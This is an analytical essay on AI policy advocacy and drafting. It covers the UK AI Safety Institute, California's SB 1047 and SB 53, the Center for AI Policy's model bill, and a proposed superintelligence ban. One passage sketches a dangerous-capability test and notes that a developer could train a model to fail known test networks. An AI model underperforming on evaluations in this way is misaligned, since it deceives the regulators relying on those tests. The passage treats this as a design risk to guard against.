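Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of its international AI summit at Bletchley Park. The institute tests advanced models and studies their risks. It grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier that year under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned publicly about the race to build AGI.

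The idea of measuring AI inside government was at least two years old, since the most ambitious version of Whittlestone and Clark's plan was a new department for that purpose. Klein also said in his July interview that governments should bring together 300 excellent AI experts and pay them well, so that the expertise would be there when a policy needed it. The institute resembles both suggestions, but that doesn't show that ministers took the idea from either.

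There is better evidence that earlier career choices mattered. Jade Leung, who had commented on Flynn's essay in 2017 and worked on AI governance at Oxford and OpenAI, became the institute's chief technology officer. Politico reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI, though it gave no names with the claim. Wiblin, speaking from London that summer, thought extinction risk was more prominent in British policy than in Washington.

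Britain could set up its AI Safety Institute quickly because it didn't need a new law. Ministers could hire researchers and ask companies for access to their models, whereas a licensing system would have required a bill and a definition of frontier AI. Britain therefore needed people who understood the technology far more than it needed draft legislation. But the institute had no legal power to make a company cooperate or to stop a release.

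### California's SB 1047

California got a complete bill in February 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm.

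The bill combined several items from Muehlhauser's list, including testing, security, shutdown and liability. Specialists had discussed some of these before 2023. ABC News notes in *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* that the bill used the same computation threshold as Biden's order. Only eight months before the bill, Wasil had visited Washington without a draft. Turning ideas into legal text evidently did not take very long once a legislator wanted it.

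The California proposal's public supporters were mainly a legislator and advocacy groups, not officials who had spent years building career capital. Career advisers had focused on Washington, so few people who followed their advice would have been in Sacramento. Money from the same funder still played some part, since Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022.

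The threshold attracted some of the strongest criticism. The investor Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. People who had written such rules acknowledged to ABC News that computation was an imperfect way to identify dangerous models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. Wiener then introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. In 2017, klevanoff had predicted that early proposals would give people something specific to argue about and revise, and the failed bill did this for both sides.

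### Prepared people and private drafts

The executive order is the best evidence that preparation helped. Matheny knew which law to use, RAND could help write the text, and the White House had people who understood it. But Matheny had already directed the intelligence community's research agency before CSET existed, so his success supports Open Philanthropy's decision to fund experienced people more than it supports the advice that graduates spend years building career capital. Wasil got dozens of meetings within a few months of starting policy work, though he might have achieved more in them if he had known Congress better.

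The strongest evidence that the field had no drafts ready comes from Congress. Staffers asked Wasil for a bill, and he had none. Muehlhauser knew of no idea that was ready to carry out. According to a commenter on Wasil's account, at least one person who was gaining influence in government had already left to do research because the AI governance community had nothing for them to ask for.

Some policy ideas already existed, but few people could see them. Abi Olvera had collected 443 AI policy ideas for Rethink Priorities between mid-2022 and early 2023, many of them from private documents. She limited access to the database mainly to people already working in the field, so a congressional aide looking for a proposal was unlikely to find one there. She wanted to protect unpublished work and avoid spreading dangerous information, and she worried that people might act on ideas that most specialists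 opposed. That worry was reasonable, because she had assigned many of the ratings quickly and the database had no column for possible harm.

Besides collecting ideas, Alstott had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, according to an email he sent on 19 April 2023, the day of Matheny's testimony. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, which RAND's spokesperson said was because the proposal was not yet final. When Wasil arrived the following month to promote his own licensing system, staffers were still asking him for a draft.

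## Is the shortage one of ideas, finished drafts or advocates?

The Center for AI Policy, the group that Wasil helped after his trip to Washington, published a complete model bill in April 2024. A revised version a year later would have required private auditors to check the most advanced AI systems and let a small new government office block a release if it was not satisfied with the audit. The group never had more than ten full-time staff, but it held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. The bill did not become law. In June 2025 the group ran short of money, stopped most of its work and laid off most of its staff. It estimated that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

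A finished draft existed by 2025, but people disagreed about what was still missing. Some thought the field lacked advocates, others thought it lacked usable drafts, and a third group thought it still didn't know which policies would help. The first view would lead a newcomer into lobbying, the second into drafting, and the third into research.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Jason Green-Lowe, the group's executive director, blamed the lack of advocates. In 2025 he estimated that American AI governance had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

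He made the count from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He put researchers, fellows and policy analysts in one group, and people in government relations, communications and similar jobs in the other. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers and people who worked on recruitment.

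Green-Lowe also left out his own staff of ten, because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. Counting them all as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1, while including British institutes such as GovAI would have raised it. He classified many people after a quick look at their profiles and did not publish the list, so others can't easily check his judgements.

A ratio alone does not show that a field has too many researchers. To argue that this field does, Green-Lowe compared it to a building site. A crew of 1,000 can make good use of a full-time surveyor, but a crew of two would build more houses if both picked up hammers. In his view, AI policy research is like surveying because it changes nothing until someone persuades a legislator to use it.

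The comparison fits Congress better than it fits the rest of government. RAND's researchers gave draft provisions directly to the White House in 2023, without needing a separate advocate. Congressional staff have less time and often less knowledge. In December 2024 Green-Lowe met people in at least five offices who were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. A conversation could correct that mistake where another research paper probably would not.

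He also had a stake in the argument, because he was asking for donations to save his own group when he made it. A former colleague later blamed the group's closure on hiring too quickly, a lack of technical expertise, and some funders' fear that clumsy advocacy would turn AI safety into a partisan issue. But the colleague agreed that the field neglected advocacy, and knew of more than ten fellowships that prepared people for research but none that led directly to advocacy. Newcomers who want to become advocates therefore face less competition but get much less help.

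### Eleven ideas without a text

Green-Lowe also listed eleven "orphaned" policies, which he considered good ideas that nobody was taking to the people who could adopt them. One was a waiver of competition law, in which the government would promise not to prosecute AI developers for agreeing on minimum safety standards. Rival companies normally may not meet to agree on how they do business, so developers can say that the law prevents them from setting such standards together. Green-Lowe thought few companies really feared prosecution, but that a waiver would remove a convenient excuse. Nobody had written the letter for the official in charge of competition cases to sign.

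Another idea was to require developers to insure against harm from their models. Insurers would then have a reason to check developers' precautions and charge more if those were poor. Green-Lowe's own group had supported this but never worked out how much cover to require, which harms it should include, or who would pay if a very large claim bankrupted the insurer.

The windfall clause was also on the list. O'Keefe and colleagues had published its payment formula years earlier, but Green-Lowe knew of no sample text that a company could add to its charter.

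These examples support a different conclusion from the one he drew from his ratio. Most of the eleven needed a written draft before anything else. An advocate who took the insurance idea to Congress would have had the same trouble Wasil had in 2023.

One reader replied that a field should have many more ideas than drafts, because some ideas turn out to be bad on closer inspection. The reader thought three of the policies, including the waiver, were very likely to help. They could not tell whether three others would help or harm. Insurance, for example, might lead companies to take more risks. Green-Lowe accepted that ideas should outnumber drafts, but he objected to the time people spent on ideas, because thinking of a policy should be quick compared with drafting it.

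### From a duty to test to a test an agency can enforce

Proposals often call for "guardrails" or "evaluations" without saying what these involve. In a 2023 order, President Biden told agencies to "create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", which left them to decide what to measure and what result was good enough.

Suppose a law requires developers to test powerful models for dangerous capabilities before release. An official still could not tell whether a company had obeyed it. A usable draft has to settle several points, here with made-up numbers:

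- **The danger:** the model can break into a company's computer network without human help.
- **The models covered:** all those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and modified versions of them. People can remove a model's safeguards with a small fraction of the computation that went into training it, so the tester should also try the model without them.
- **The task:** the tester builds 50 practice networks that the developer has never seen. Otherwise the developer could train the model to fail on those particular networks.
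- **The effort:** the model gets standard hacking tools and a fixed budget for each network. With too little time, it would look safer than it is.
- **The limit:** if the model breaks into five or more networks, the company may not release it until it has added safeguards and passed a new test.
- **The enforcer:** a named agency approves the testers, inspects their records and can block a release.

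The agency would still have to allow for luck. A model that can break into 15% of such networks would get into seven or eight of the 50 on average, but has about an 11% chance of getting into four or fewer and passing. A safer model with a 5% success rate has about a 10% chance of failing. If the company can take the test five times on fresh networks and submit its best result, the more dangerous model's chance of passing rises to about 45%. The draft must therefore limit the number of attempts. It could also require a larger test. With 200 networks and a limit of 20, the chance of either mistake on a single attempt falls below 2%.

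This draft needs engineers to design the networks, statisticians to set the limit, and lawyers to identify the agency's power to enforce it. Choosing the agency also takes knowledge of the agencies themselves. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology told Green-Lowe's group that the institute was not a regulator and did not want to become one for AI safety. The group decided that the Commerce Department would need a new office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same in December 2024.

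*Position* (2024) makes the general case that AI governance needs technical research and talent. Badly designed registration, disclosure or approval rules could burden researchers and favour large companies over small ones without making products safe. The paper calls for technical research aimed at regulatory proposals already under discussion, and for closer work between researchers and policymakers. If this is right, a software engineer could do more for AI policy by designing tests at a government institute than by taking a general policy degree.

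### A review that recommended both

In 2025 Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to review neglected work in AI safety. He named four top projects, in no particular order. One was to talk to policymakers about the risk of extinction, and another was to write legislation to reduce that risk. The other two concerned the welfare of animals after transformative AI arrives.

The review offers less independent support for advocacy than it might seem. Dickens had three months and no background in policy. He chose early on to concentrate on advocacy and animal welfare because he believed they were neglected, so he did not compare specific advocacy projects with specific research projects. His evidence that advocacy was neglected included Green-Lowe's ratio. He also chose to spend little time on which policies were best because he thought many would help.

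Dickens's case for drafting is stronger, because it rests partly on how legislatures work. Legislators often sponsor bills that outsiders have written, and many who would support a bill on AI risk would never write one themselves. Someone who had worked on such legislation told him that few people were doing this work and that more should. Dickens also noted that specialist lawyers can turn an outline into a bill without knowing much about AI. For the testing law above, though, engineers would have to choose the test first.

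Dickens was less worried than Flynn about early mistakes. The first environmental laws were weak, and legislators later strengthened them. In a brief look at history, he found that weak regulation led to stronger regulation more often than not, though he also found examples of the opposite. This answers the fear that a first law will be too weak, but it does much less to answer Flynn's fear that a first law might push in the wrong direction, because legislators who later add to it may make the harm worse.

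*Lobbying and Policy Change*, a 2009 book on lobbying outside AI that Dickens consulted for the review, reports that most factors did not predict whether lobbying succeeded. One of the best predictors was how many former policymakers a side employed as lobbyists. Advocacy groups therefore have good reason to hire people who have worked in government, so following the old advice to build career capital there can also prepare someone for advocacy.

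### Questions that a draft cannot answer

The main funder has still not claimed to know which policies work. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in 2025 that they would test different approaches and change course as they learned. This is much more active than waiting, but it starts from the same uncertainty.

Even Dickens, who favoured a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI, left several questions open:

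- What equipment and organisations would governments need to enforce a halt?
- Which warning signs should trigger one, and what precautions should end it?
- How could a law define AI that improves itself, in order to ban it?
- Would regulation slow careful developers while reckless ones carried on?

The first three are questions of design, and people can work on them while others campaign. The last is the doubt that Muehlhauser raised in 2020, and depending on the answer, a policy that seems good could turn out to be harmful. Dickens thought international cooperation could avoid this problem, but acknowledged that he had not dealt with the problem properly. He referred readers who wanted a fuller plan to work by Barnett and Scher, which sets out research questions rather than policies.

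Green-Lowe thought the time for such doubts had passed. He estimated that his group's strict rules would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. Against this he set a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths. At $1 million per life, that is worth:

0.001 × 1,000,000,000 × $1,000,000 = $1 trillion

On these assumptions, the benefit is about a thousand times the yearly cost, so the expense is no reason to hesitate. But a policy that raised the risk of the same catastrophe by 0.1% would do $1 trillion of harm. In this calculation, the effect on risk matters far more than the cost of compliance, but whether that effect is good remains an open question. Green-Lowe had fair reasons to expect a benefit from an audit, which mainly gives a company a second opinion, but a rule that changed which country led in AI would need much more study.

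The choice between research and advocacy also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Dickens thought that ideally the field would develop for 10 to 20 years, reach a consensus and only then campaign for what it had agreed on. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at 25% to 75%. If it arrives that soon, a new researcher would do best to choose a question that a legislator will face in the next year or two.

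### Two texts, and continuing disagreement

California now has a binding law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener turned the bill into a transparency measure for the largest AI companies, drawing on recommendations from a group of experts that Governor Newsom had convened (Senator Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, 2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, though some provisions start later (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

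Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report a critical incident or breaks its own safety framework, and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it ignores its published promises, which also gives it a reason to promise less.

Critics objected to the law's design from the start. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened it by dropping provisions on safety and liability after technology companies lobbied them. This is some of the best evidence for Green-Lowe's view, because the stronger text existed and its supporters could not protect it.

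In September, Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, accusing it of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

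Officials must also decide how to apply the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's choices here will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. This work suits people who followed the early advice to join a government agency, though the agency is in Sacramento rather than Washington.

The second text, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is far more ambitious. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules in place, and permanently ban superintelligence. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

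Employees of leading AI companies endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thought the present course would most likely end in catastrophe. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. But only a year earlier, Green-Lowe had said that mentioning a ban on superintelligence to congressional staff usually brought blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. An advocate's sense of what is politically possible can evidently go out of date quickly.

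The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Without the word "match", the bill would ban far less. The magazine *Reason* objected in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

A better definition would not settle whether an American pause makes the world safer. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere, but their summary does not make the American pause conditional on other countries joining. Supporters expect the pause to prevent a disaster, while someone who shares Muehlhauser's old worry could read the same text and expect less careful developers to take the lead.

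Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. According to *Reason*, Casar now wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. In 2025, Dickens listed that ban among the ideas he liked but noted that somebody still had to work out how it would operate.
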